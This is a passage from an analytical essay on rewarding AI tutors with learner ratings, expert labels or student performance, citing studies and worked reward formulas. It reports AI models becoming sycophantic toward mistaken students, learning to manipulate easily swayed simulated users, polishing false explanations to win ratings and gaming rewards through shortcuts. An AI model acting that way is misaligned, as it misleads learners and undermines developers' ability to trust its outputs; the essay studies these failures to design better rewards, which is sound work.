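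Their theorem applies when the same events always look the same to the rater. It compares a system that is best according to the ratings with one that is truly best. If neither is optimal by the other's standard, the system that the ratings favour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem does not establish how often the two standards favour different systems in real tutoring, which is an empirical question.

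The problem disappears if the student's trust matches the tutor's record. A student who knew that these guesses were right only half the time would value them at 0 and prefer the honest reply. But she would need to know the tutor's record on this kind of question, and training keeps changing that record.

A developer could instead try to correct for what students believe. In four small simulated cases, the usual method never found the best behaviour, while a version given the rater's exact beliefs found it in three. But the student gives a confident explanation the same rating whether it is right or wrong. Her ratings therefore show only how she values right and wrong explanations together, and no analysis of them can recover a separate value for each.

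### Choosing among twelve texts or searching all of them

Persuasive features do little harm until something selects for them, so the method of selection matters as much as the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how optimisation pressure changes what a model writes. Reinforcement learning often combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a number β sets how much the reward counts. The ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each text by e^(βr), where r is the text's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

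In the simplest case, a share p of the texts has some feature, and these texts all score g points higher than the rest. After training, their share is

p·e^(βg) / (p·e^(βg) + 1 − p).

Suppose that one explanation in a thousand is wrong but extremely persuasive and scores 3 points higher than the others on the Bradley-Terry scale, so raters would prefer it to any of the others 95% of the time. Training raises its share from 0.1% to 2% at β = 1, to 29% at β = 2 and to 89% at β = 3.

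Now suppose the developer takes twelve explanations from the starting model and lets ratings choose among them, much as *AXIS* chose from its small pool. The chance that the twelve include one of the misleading explanations is 1 − 0.999^12, or about 1.2%. If they don't include one, collecting more ratings can't add one. An expert could also read all twelve before learners rate them.

A related method, best-of-N sampling, writes N answers to each question and shows the one that the reward model scores highest. With twelve answers, no answer can become more than twelve times as likely as it was under the starting model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives log N − (N − 1)/N as the upper limit on the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved. For twelve answers, the limit is about 1.57.

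Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling, because every update starts from the model that the previous update produced. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the consequences with models from the GPT-3 family. A large reward model played the part of the human raters and defined true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers then optimised against the smaller ones. They fitted true quality with

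- d(α − βd) for best-of-N,
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the earlier one). Under both formulas, true quality rises at first and later falls, although the smaller reward model's score keeps going up.

In this experiment the stand-in for the raters was right by definition, so the decline came entirely from the smaller models imitating it imperfectly. Real learners would also make mistakes in their ratings. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, and a single course might not collect that many.

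However, reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true quality than best-of-N before declining, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A developer who stopped training at the peak would do well, but finding the peak requires a measure of true quality, which learners' ratings don't supply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods that skip the reward model and train directly on preferences don't avoid the decline either. It also found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

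### Agreeing with the student's mistake

Agreeing with learners might raise a tutor's ratings. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Suppose the tutor correctly calls the satisfaction survey ordinal, and the student replies that, according to her lecture notes, it is nominal. A sycophantic tutor would agree with her, on the grounds that the survey's answers are only words. She would leave with her mistake confirmed and might well press thumbs-up.

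Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested how often AI tutors stop correcting a mistake when a student defends it. They used language models to create 360 misconceptions across six subjects, each with a correct explanation and a plausible argument a student might make for the misconception. In each dialogue, a simulated student stated the misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pressed the tutor to agree. The researchers then judged whether the tutor's second reply still corrected the mistake.

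GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since overtaken by newer models, gave in about 14% of the time. Their weaknesses differed.

| How the student pressed the tutor | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Used advanced terms from the wrong context | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appealed to notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asked the tutor not to say they were wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

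These rates depend on where one draws the line between correcting gently and backing down. The same two models judged the replies first, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own. The authors settled all 530 disagreements themselves and counted 520 as sycophancy. They accept that a tutor should sometimes defer to a teacher's conventions, for instance on notation, and they did not test whether students learned less.

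The benchmark shows sycophancy that training on ratings could amplify, though it doesn't show that ratings caused it. In the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, optimisation amplifies a behaviour that the model already shows and has almost no effect on one that it practically never shows. If a tutor gives in 14% of the time and giving in scores one point higher with students, then by the earlier formula, training at β = 1 would raise the rate to 31%. The same training would raise a rate of 0.1% to only about 0.3%.

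The one-point advantage is hypothetical, and real students may not reward agreement. Bo's students rated the two chatbots equally. But Shapira and colleagues found that learned rewards were often higher for agreeing with a false belief, and that this changed the trained model's behaviour in every setup they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. To penalise agreement only when the student is wrong, a developer needs to know which student beliefs are false, and the ratings do not provide that information.

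Average ratings can also hide the problem. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A tutor could similarly learn to correct confident students and agree with easily discouraged ones. Nobody has shown this with real students, but if it happened, a check on a random sample of conversations could easily miss it.

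The best-known case outside the laboratory is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a fuller account a few days later, it explained that the update's new reward, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believed that this reward, together with other changes in the update, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

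OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The fault got past the pre-release checks, which included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI did try the update on a small number of users, and measures such as their thumbs-up ratings and preferences came out well. But these measures were much the same kind of signal as the one OpenAI had added to training, so they were poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to please. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users liked it.

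## The case for dividing the judgement between learners and experts

With its April 2025 update, OpenAI sided with its users over some of its expert testers. A developer can avoid choosing between the two by asking each group only about what it can judge. Learners can report whether an explanation was clear and what studying with the tutor was like. For correctness, the developer needs a source that can verify it, such as an expert, an answer key or a program that checks the working.

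The main argument for dividing the judgement is that learners and experts know different things. If a student can't tell right explanations from wrong ones, collecting more of that student's ratings won't separate the two, but a single check by someone who knows the subject will. A teaching assistant needs only a few seconds to see that the satisfaction survey's variable is ordinal. But a first-term student can tell more easily than the assistant whether they followed the explanation.

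The two kinds of label also differ in other ways.

| | Learner ratings | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater can know | Whether the explanation was easy to follow, and where it became confusing | Whether the content is true and the reasoning valid |
| Incentives | To get on with the work and be polite; approving an error costs nothing at the time | Pay or professional duty; no personal need to understand the explanation |
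| Timing | Seconds after reading, in the middle of studying | Usually later, from a transcript |
| Missing ratings | Many, and unhappy learners may be the ones who stay silent | Few within the sample, but nothing outside it |
| Use of the scale | Often crowded at the top | More spread out, but each expert may have a different standard |
| Cost | Almost nothing | Minutes of a specialist's time per answer |
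| Typical bias | Taking an easy explanation for a true one | Overlooking what beginners find hard |

### Missing and generous ratings

How often learners leave a rating depends heavily on how the system asks. *ClassAid* (2026) describes a system that gives students AI feedback during programming classes. Students gave 29 likes and 24 dislikes to 1,107 messages, so about 95% got no reaction. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), an AI programming tutor asked for an optional rating after each failed submission, and students rated about 38% of the sampled responses.

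Missing ratings distort the approval rate when satisfied and dissatisfied learners are not equally likely to respond. Suppose 100 students read a misleading explanation, which leaves 80 satisfied and 20 confused. If half of the satisfied students and a tenth of the confused ones rate it, the developer sees 40 thumbs-up and 2 thumbs-down, which is about 95% approval, although only 80% of the students were satisfied.

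Something like this may happen on Ringle, an online platform where people learn English from human tutors. After a lesson, learners can award up to five stars, write a review and say whether they would meet the tutor again. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Tutors in the Gig Economy with Automated Feedback*, sampled 10,000 lessons from one month. A substantial share had no learner feedback, and the ratings learners did leave were strongly skewed towards the top. Ringle shows the stars and reviews to the tutor, which gives learners a reason to be kind, but it keeps their answers about meeting the tutor again private so that they can be honest.

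Learners can be just as generous to a program. In *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025) studied college students who were training to be tutors and could ask GPT-3.5 for feedback on their answers. The trainees left 332 optional ratings, of which 94% were "helpful" and only six were "incorrect". Thomas and colleagues suggest that some of this may be politeness. The trainees also chose whether to request feedback and whether to rate it, so satisfied trainees were probably overrepresented. The six "incorrect" ratings count only the errors that trainees noticed and reported, so they don't measure how often GPT-3.5 was wrong.

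A single scale can also mix several questions. In *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, a rating of 5 meant that the feedback was helpful and the student had fixed everything, 3 meant that it made sense but didn't help, and 1 meant that it was misleading or wrong. The researchers counted 4 and 5 as helpful and the rest as unhelpful. This suited their aim of predicting helpfulness, but it grouped students who had caught a false statement with students who had read a true but useless one.

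Learners can rate clarity and correctness separately if a survey asks about each one. In *LLM-based Multimodal Feedback Produces Equivalent Learning and Better Student Perceptions* (2026), 180 learners rated feedback from either an AI system or educators. They found the AI feedback clearer, simpler and more specific, and rated the two about equally for correctness. Their clarity ratings are good evidence that the AI feedback was clearer, because an explanation is clear if its readers find it so, but their correctness ratings show only how correct the feedback seemed to them.

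Experts sometimes notice differences that don't appear in students' ratings. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) compared AI-assisted feedback on university students' work with ordinary feedback. Students rated the two as almost equally useful, but experts preferred the AI-assisted version in 65 pairs and the ordinary one in only 4. Most of these preferences were mild. Some of the contrast probably comes from the method, since a person comparing two texts side by side can spot small differences that would not show up in separate ratings.

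### What experts overlook about beginners

Experts have done the basic steps of their subject so often that they no longer notice them, which makes it hard for them to see where a beginner will struggle. *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) gives an example from algebra. Researchers asked 105 teachers to rank six types of problem by how hard students would find them. Some were equations, and others put similar mathematics into words. Ninth-grade students who had completed a year of algebra solved more than half of the word problems but fewer than 30% of the equations.

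The 39 high school teachers expected the opposite. They reasoned that equations were "pure math", whereas students would have to translate a story into an equation before solving it. Their ranking of the problems was unrelated to how students performed (a rank correlation of 0, where 1 is perfect agreement). The 30 middle school teachers, who had studied less university-level mathematics, ranked the problems quite accurately (0.73).

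Middle school teachers also work with younger students, and that experience might explain their better judgement. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* makes this less likely. It found a similar pattern in 48 trainee teachers, among whom those with more advanced mathematics education were more likely to believe that students must master equations before they can solve story problems.

An expert who picks the better of two explanations may favour a compact derivation that a beginner can't follow. This is a good reason not to rely on experts to judge clarity, but they can still check whether the derivation is valid.

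Experts also disagree about how much help a tutor should give. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI in CS50*, studied the chatbot in Harvard's introductory computer science course. They asked 29 people who had taught in the course to compare the existing chatbot with a version instructed to give more hints and leading questions, using 50 student questions. On debugging questions, the teachers preferred the existing version by 53% to 46%, but those with at least two semesters of experience preferred the new version by 52% to 46%.

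Students had been much less divided, and 94% found the course's AI tools helpful. The chatbot had instructions not to write students' code for them, but 22% of its replies contained blocks of code. Students can like a correct reply even when it does work they should have done themselves.

### When experts disagree about quality

In some fields, experts hardly agree on which answers are good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists practised with the rating scales together for 90 minutes, then rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The researchers measured their agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses. It was 0.20 for correctness, 0.30 for active listening and 0.09 for whether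 a response made the limits of an AI clear. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.40 is poor.

Much of the disagreement came from different standards. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 on stating their limits, because they did not remind the user that they came from an AI. Another was satisfied if a response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 96% of the cases where the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2. The average of 3 matches neither standard, and adding more psychiatrists would change the mix of standards without showing which is right.

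The correlations make the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. The psychiatrists' ratings typically deviated by only about half a point, and an intraclass correlation comes out low when all the responses are of similar quality. But training on preferences depends on exactly these small differences between responses.

Psychiatry is close to a worst case for expert labels because no answer key exists for what to say to a distressed person. The case for dividing the judgement is strongest in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a question about variable types, for example, has a correct answer. Even there, it applies more to whether an explanation is true than to whether it teaches well.

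### Rubrics for tutoring

A rubric, or list of separate criteria, can stop a rater's general impression from deciding everything. Scarlatos, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Validity of Automatically Generated Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, wrote one for the short messages that students see after choosing a wrong answer to a multiple-choice maths question. It has five yes-or-no items:

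- The message makes no incorrect statements and is relevant to the student's answer.
- It doesn't reveal the correct answer.
- It makes a suggestion that would lead the student towards the correct answer.
- It correctly identifies the student's error.
- Its tone is encouraging.

A student can judge the tone of an AI tutor's message and find out whether its suggestion helps. She usually can't tell whether the message contains false statements, so checking for them requires a rater who can solve the problem.

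Even such raters don't always agree. Two sets of human annotations of the same 80 messages showed only moderate agreement on correctness, with a kappa of 0.53 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). The kappa for tone was 0.29. The correctness item combines truth and relevance, which may account for some of the disagreement on correctness.

Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, asked four annotators with advanced degrees in computing to compare tutors' replies to students' mistakes. The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72. They also agreed on how to rank the qualities of a reply by importance, with factual correctness at the top and clarity at the bottom. A learner who can't check the facts may have to judge mostly by the qualities the annotators ranked lowest, such as clarity.

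A worked solution makes labelling easier because the rater can compare the tutor's reply with it instead of solving the problem first. Petukhova and Kochmar included one when they tested three language models as judges. The models' choices matched the human annotators' choices 58% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. These were choices about overall quality, so the figures don't measure how often the models missed a false statement.

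Some expert labels have little to do with whether a reply is true. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) scored replies by whether they identified the student's mistake, located it, offered guidance and made the next step clear. On this measure, the larger language models came close to expert human tutors. More polite replies tended to score lower. If students like politeness, training a tutor on their ratings could move it away from what these experts consider good teaching.

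Teachers' preferences can have the same limitation. In *PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 30 teachers used sliders to control how a tutor taught, for example by asking for more hints or fewer direct explanations. Of these, 73% preferred the conversation they had adjusted over one with the controls switched off. This is not surprising, because they had kept adjusting it until they were satisfied. The result also concerns the style of teaching more than the truth of what the tutor said.

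### Checking correctness without an expert

Experts can't read everything a popular tutor writes. By November 2024, the CS50 chatbot had processed 10 million queries, whereas the 29 teachers in Liu and colleagues' comparison made 1,309 judgements between them. Developers therefore need automatic checks for most answers.

| Automatic check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
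| Answer key | The final answer matches the expected one | Faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer; a mistake in the key |
| Program tests | The code works on the tested inputs | Failures on other inputs |
| Calculator or equation solver | The calculation is right | A correct calculation for the wrong problem |
| Proof checker | Every step of a formal proof is valid | A formal statement that differs from what the tutor told the student |
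| Language model | An explanation in ordinary prose appears to be correct | Errors that sound convincing |

Calculators and proof checkers are extremely reliable at their own tasks. Most of the risk comes from translating a student's question into a form they can process. A correct answer key is also reliable, but it covers very little of an explanation. Even when given the correct solutions, GPT-4 made errors in its comments on the Munich statistics exam.

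A language model can check a whole explanation, but it is more likely to make mistakes. In Scarlatos and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-4's judgements of correctness matched human judgements 77% of the time. It tended to approve messages that sounded convincing, especially when checking them required a calculation. In one problem, a shop took 20% off a jacket and then another 10% off the reduced price, for a total discount of 28%. A student answered 8%. GPT-4 approved a message telling the student that they had added the two discounts, even though adding them would have given 30%.

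Models in 2026 are far better at mathematics than GPT-4 was, so 77% is probably too low for a current checker. But the right answer isn't always enough to catch an error. For the jacket message, the checker also has to work out how a student might have arrived at 8%. Scarlatos and colleagues found that this kind of diagnosis caused most of the failures when models wrote the messages, and it may remain difficult after the arithmetic has become easy.

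Good results on other qualities don't show that a model can check facts. The model judges in *PIVOT* agreed very closely with people (kappa above 0.89), but they were judging the type of teaching move, relevance and fluency. A developer can test a checker's false approval rate by giving it explanations that experts know to be wrong. If it approves none of 100, the true rate is probably below 3%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1% takes about 300, again with none approved. The test should include convincing errors from the trained tutor, since the checker will have to catch these.

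How much of the conversation a fact-checker receives also matters. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) uses separate models to check a tutor's facts and to judge whether the tutoring suits the student. The fact-checking model receives only the topic and one of the tutor's replies, while the other model receives the student's preferences and the full dialogues. This separation stops the student's preferences from influencing the fact-check. However, a reply like "Yes, exactly" may contain nothing to check without the student's previous message, so a fact-checker limited in this way could miss the error when a tutor agrees that the satisfaction survey is nominal.

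### Adding the scores or using a gate

Suppose a developer now has a correctness label C, which is 1 for a correct explanation and 0 for a wrong one, and an average learner rating L for clarity, from 0 to 1. A weighted sum combines them as

reward = wC + (1 − w)L,

where w is the weight on correctness. A gate multiplies them instead:

reward = C × L.

Under the gate, a wrong explanation earns nothing, however clear it is. The table uses invented clarity ratings and w = 0.2, the weight correctness would have as one of five equally weighted items in a rubric.

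| Explanation of the survey variable | C | L | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ordinal", clear | 1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "Ordinal", muddled | 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| "Nominal", clear | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |
| "Nominal", muddled | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |

With the weighted sum, the clear wrong explanation scores 0.72 and the muddled right one scores 0.60. In general, a wrong explanation scores higher than a right one when its lead on clarity exceeds w / (1 − w), where w is the weight on correctness. Here that threshold is 0.25. If w is at least 0.5, a wrong explanation cannot score higher, because its lead would have to exceed 1, but many rubrics give correctness much less weight.

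The weighted sum also has a problem when all of the tutor's attempts at a question are wrong. The clearest one still earns the most, so training teaches the tutor to explain its mistakes more clearly. A higher weight reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Under the gate, all of the attempts earn 0 and the tutor learns nothing from that question.

Petukhova and Kochmar found a case of a weighted sum favouring an error. They scored replies out of 4.55 on eight qualities, from locating the mistake to tone, but factual correctness was not one of them. In one conversation, a third of some thank-you cards contained gift cards, and a tutor's reply said that this meant three out of every five. That reply scored 3.03 and a nonsensical one scored 0.78, although the annotators judged them equally poor. Training on the weighted scores would have taught the reward model that the false reply was clearly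 better. One of their sets of instructions for model judges instead includes a rule that a factually incorrect reply should never win.

Weighted sums don't always cause trouble. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored each possible tutor reply as

s = λy + (1 − λ)r,

where y is the predicted chance that the student answers the next question correctly, r is a model's rating of the reply's teaching quality, and λ was normally 0.5. Accuracy was only one of six criteria behind r, so a reply with a false statement could in principle make up for it with a high y. But after training on these scores, the share of replies that the judge considered accurate was 97%, slightly above the 95% before this step. If few of the replies available for training are both false and attractive, a weighted sum has little opportunity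 to reward one.

Scarlatos and colleagues' 2024 rubric gives a message 0 if it is incorrect, and otherwise scores it by the share of five criteria that it meets. Without the rule for incorrect messages, a false message that met the other four criteria would score 0.8, twice as much as a correct message that met only one of them. The researchers used GPT-4's scores to train Llama 2, a small language model. The share of correct messages was 63% with instructions alone and 70% after training on the scores. It reached 77% when they added human-written feedback for a different wrong answer as examples of what to avoid. GPT-4 also judged the final messages, so some of this increase may reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's scoring rather than greater correctness.

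A gate can encourage vagueness, since a message that claims little is unlikely to contain a mistake. Scarlatos and colleagues saw this in messages written by GPT-4, which often avoided errors by not specifying what the student had done wrong. A message like "Remember to simplify first" is hard to fault but may not help much. The rest of the reward has to discourage such messages. Learners' ratings are useful for this because a confused student can tell that a message didn't help.

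### When the checker makes mistakes

The gate's reliability depends on the accuracy of its correctness check. GPT-4 approved about 82% of correct messages and 30% of incorrect ones, calculated from the accuracy figures that Scarlatos and colleagues report. With this checker and the clarity ratings from the table, the clear but wrong explanation scores 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27 on average instead of 0. The muddled but right explanation still scores higher, at 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41. A wrong explanation would need to be more than about 2.7 times as clear as a right one to score higher.

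This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to style. But GPT-4 tended to approve errors that sounded convincing, and learners may like the same errors. If the checker approved 60% of clear, polished but wrong explanations, they would score 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54, higher than the muddled correct one. The tutor could then raise both its clarity ratings and its approval rate from the checker by polishing false explanations, much as Wen's models did with human raters.

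The checker should therefore not make the same mistakes as the learners. A calculator is useful even if it can check only part of an explanation, because a confident tone doesn't affect it. A second language model may add less protection if it has similar weaknesses to the first.

Mistakes in the answer key matter more with a gate than with a weighted sum. If the satisfaction survey is wrongly listed as nominal, the gate gives every correct explanation 0 and a clear false one 0.9. The weighted sum also favours the false explanation, but only by 0.92 to 0.72. It is therefore worth having an expert recheck any question where a capable tutor's answers repeatedly differ from the key.

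Learners can help decide what else the expert should check. In *StudentBench* (2026), experts ranked 12 AI tutors for the GRE, an admission test for graduate study, by the accuracy of their examples. The paper compares these rankings with how often students disputed the tutors' practice material. In the quantitative part, the tutors that experts ranked as more accurate tended to have fewer disputes, with a rank correlation of 0.90. In the verbal part, the correlation was 0.41, which could easily be chance with so few tutors. An expert with time to check more answers could therefore start with the mathematics answers that students dispute. The expert would still need to read a random sample for verbal subjects and for errors that students don't notice.

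## The case for rewarding what students can do afterwards

Experts can check whether an explanation is true, but that doesn't tell them whether students will learn from it. A developer could instead give students another problem after they read an explanation, without asking whether they felt helped. If students who read one explanation solve more problems than students who read another, the first explanation gets the higher reward.

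Suppose the tutor tells the statistics student that the satisfaction survey is nominal, and she is then asked about a survey that records pain as none, mild or severe. If she believed the tutor, she will probably call this variable nominal too and get it wrong, so the explanation loses its reward. The platform only needs the right answer to the pain question. The student doesn't have to notice the tutor's error, and no expert has to read the explanation. A convincing false explanation is less likely to be rewarded than an unconvincing one, because a student who doubts it has a better chance of getting the next question right.

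### Random help for a million students

CK-12 is an American non-profit organisation that offers free online science courses for middle and high school students. When a student gets a practice question wrong, its system shows one piece of help and lets the student try again. The help may be a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, definitions of key words, the first letter of the answer or the removal of a wrong option. Experts wrote all of this material. For most questions, the system had three to seven choices, which sometimes included giving no help.

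To find out which piece of help worked best for each question, Schmucker and colleagues had the system choose one at random, first in biology and then in five other courses, between August 2022 and May 2023. The system answered more than 23.8 million requests for help from about a million students. Because the choice was random, students who saw a hint were similar on average to those who saw a paragraph, so any later difference came from the help. After excluding questions with too little data, the researchers could compare 43,355 pieces of help on 10,210 questions.

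They scored each action with

reward = 0.4 × (second attempt correct) + 0.6 × (estimated ability).

The first term is 1 if the student gets the question right on the second try and 0 otherwise. The ability estimate uses the student's first answers throughout the practice session and accounts for how hard the questions were. Help therefore gets a higher reward if it improves the student's answers to other questions as well as the current one. The table gives the results for one biology question about proteins in cell membranes.

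| Help shown | Second attempt correct | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | −0.17 |
| Hint on the meaning of "mono-" | 69.3% | 0.20 |
| Hint on the meaning of "integral" | 25.5% | −0.22 |
| Paragraph from the lesson | 77.4% | 0.09 |
| Definitions of key words | 25.9% | −0.23 |

The paragraph produced the most correct second attempts, but the "mono-" hint had a slightly higher reward (0.39 against 0.36) because students who saw it did better over the whole session. With just under a thousand students per option, the difference in ability could be chance. The "integral" hint and the definitions more clearly did worse than no help. Neither text was false, so a check for correctness would have passed both.

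Such failures were common. Across 1,336 biology questions, help raised success on the second attempt by an average of only 6.1 percentage points over no help, and many of the help actions did no better than no help. CK-12 had been refining these courses for more than ten years, so even experts with plenty of time can evidently write hints that don't help. The system identified these hints from students' second attempts, without using anyone's opinion of them.

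In the spring and summer of 2023, Schmucker and colleagues tested the learned choices on new students. The system randomly assigned about 166,000 practice sessions to either the learned choices or random help. A session counted as completed when the student reached ten correct answers.

| Course | Second attempt correct, random → learned | Sessions completed, random → learned | Rise in estimated ability |
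|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 58.5% → 68.3% | 67.6% → 71.2% | 0.15 |
| Life science | 55.9% → 64.2% | 60.8% → 65.1% | 0.19 |
| Physical science | 55.2% → 62.6% | 50.9% → 53.5% | 0.05 |
| Earth science | 59.3% → 65.8% | 44.1% → 47.6% | 0.15 |
| Chemistry | 54.7% → 59.2% | 58.1% → 60.4% | 0.08 |
| Physics | 52.8% → 56.8% | 47.5% → 48.6% | 0.06 |

Every measure improved in every course, although in physics only the gain on second attempts is clearly more than chance. The gains in ability are small. In the biology data, individual ability estimates had a standard deviation of about 1.9, so a rise of 0.15 is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

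Random help is also a weak baseline, because it included all the actions that didn't work. In the biology data from the random phase, students got 61.5% of second attempts right under a simple rule of always showing a lesson paragraph, and 67.3% under the learned choices. Session completion was almost the same (83.7% and 84.0%). Learning from students' performance clearly beat showing help at random, but much of its advantage over the simple rule was in helping students answer the current question.

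### The next question and the first letter

Getting past the current question was a poor sign of learning. A correct second attempt at the same question correlated at 0.27 with the student's estimated ability at the end of the session, but at only 0.04 with a correct answer to the next question.

The correlation of 0.04 makes second attempts look somewhat worse than they are, because a single answer is a noisy measure. Even the ability estimate, which is calculated partly from the next answer, had a correlation of only 0.36 with it. In addition, most of the questions tested recall, so a student who has just learned that a grasshopper's exoskeleton is made of chitin may be no better prepared for the next question in the lesson.

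Rewarding second attempts also encourages shortcuts. In biology, the learned policy revealed the first letter of the answer for 31.7% of fill-in-the-blank questions and 32.6% of short-answer questions, and removed a wrong option for 26.8% of multiple-choice questions. Both hints make the second attempt easier without explaining anything. A first letter may help a student recall a half-remembered term, so this isn't necessarily bad teaching, but the study didn't test whether students still knew the term a week later.

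The combined reward should have discouraged shortcuts that didn't carry over to other questions. For many questions, however, the data did not show which action had the highest combined reward. The system chose the action that was best for second attempts unless another action had a significantly higher combined reward.

Longer-term measures need far more data. An experiment needs about 15.7σ²/δ² students for each action to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of δ between two actions, where σ² is the variance of the measure. The table applies this formula to the average gap that Schmucker and colleagues found between the best and worst actions in biology. The last column gives the share of questions on which they detected any significant difference between actions.

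| Measure | Average gap δ | Variance σ² | Students per action | Questions with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second attempt correct | 0.230 | 0.221 | about 65 | 83.2% |
| Estimated ability | 0.302 | 3.621 | about 620 | 13.3% |
| Session completed | 0.042 | 0.084 | about 750 | 9.6% |

The figures of 620 and 750 are probably too low. When estimates are noisy, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates exaggerates the true gap, and separating the best action from the second best is harder still. Williams and colleagues rewarded *AXIS* with ratings instead of performance because performance was noisy, and these numbers support that reason.

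A platform of CK-12's size can partly avoid the problem because mistakes are concentrated in a small share of questions. In biology, 15.4% of the questions accounted for 80% of the wrong answers. The problem is harder to avoid on smaller platforms. Schmucker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Prihar, Haim and others in which each piece of support had data from an average of 6.5 students, and the trained system did only slightly better than random choice.

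### What confidence added

Students using CK-12's system also rated their confidence on a three-level scale at the end of a practice session. These ratings had very low correlations with all the measures of performance, which seems to count against replacing tests with a question about how students feel.

But the system gives harder questions to students who are doing well, and Schmucker and colleagues suggest that this may explain the result. A strong student who has struggled through difficult questions may feel no more confident than a weak student who has worked through easy ones. The rating also covered the whole session, so it is only weak evidence about ratings of a single explanation. Experiments that give everyone the same test provide better evidence on felt learning.

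### Rewarding improvement instead of success

A system can also exploit a reward for correct answers by giving students problems they can already solve. De Kerpel, Thuy and Benoit (2026) reject the reward for this reason in *A Bandit-Based Approach to Educational Recommender Systems*, and they reject ratings because what students enjoy can differ from what helps them learn. They instead reward the change in a student's estimated skill from just before an exercise to just after it.

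Their estimate comes from Bayesian knowledge tracing, a standard method that keeps a running probability K that the student has mastered a skill. After a correct answer, the probability becomes

K(1 − s) / [K(1 − s) + (1 − K)g],

where s is the chance of a slip by someone who has the skill and g is the chance of a lucky guess by someone who doesn't. (The full method then adds a little for learning during the exercise.) With s = 0.1 and g = 0.2, a correct answer from a student at K = 0.95 raises the estimate by only 0.04. From a student at K = 0.5, it raises the estimate by 0.32. Easy exercises therefore stop paying.

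The reward can still misstate how much a student learned. Suppose the student at K = 0.5 had mastered the skill months ago, but the system's estimate didn't yet reflect that. Her correct answer would earn the full 0.32 because it improved the estimate, even though she learned nothing.

De Kerpel and colleagues tested their method on past records from ASSISTments. The exercises it chose had a 15.2% higher average gain than those chosen by a version that ignored differences between learners. That gain was a change in the estimate, so this result doesn't show that students would do better in an exam.

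Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, did run an exam. They taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei for five months. All the students had the same lessons and chatbot, which held back answers until students had made an effort. For half the students, chosen at random, an algorithm picked the difficulty of each practice problem. It estimated each student's mastery from their serious attempts at the code and how they used the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and started the student on the one with the best predicted result. The other students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard.

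Among the 770 students analyzed, those with the algorithm scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without devices. Beginners gained 0.215, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Students with and without the algorithm completed about the same number of problems, but those with it seem to have put more time and effort into them.

This trial is the best evidence here that aiming for estimated mastery can produce real learning. But the algorithm chose the problems and didn't influence what the chatbot said, so the trial doesn't show that the same kind of reward would make a tutor's explanations more accurate.

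### Training the tutor on a student's success

A tutor that writes its own replies can earn a performance reward simply by giving the answer away.

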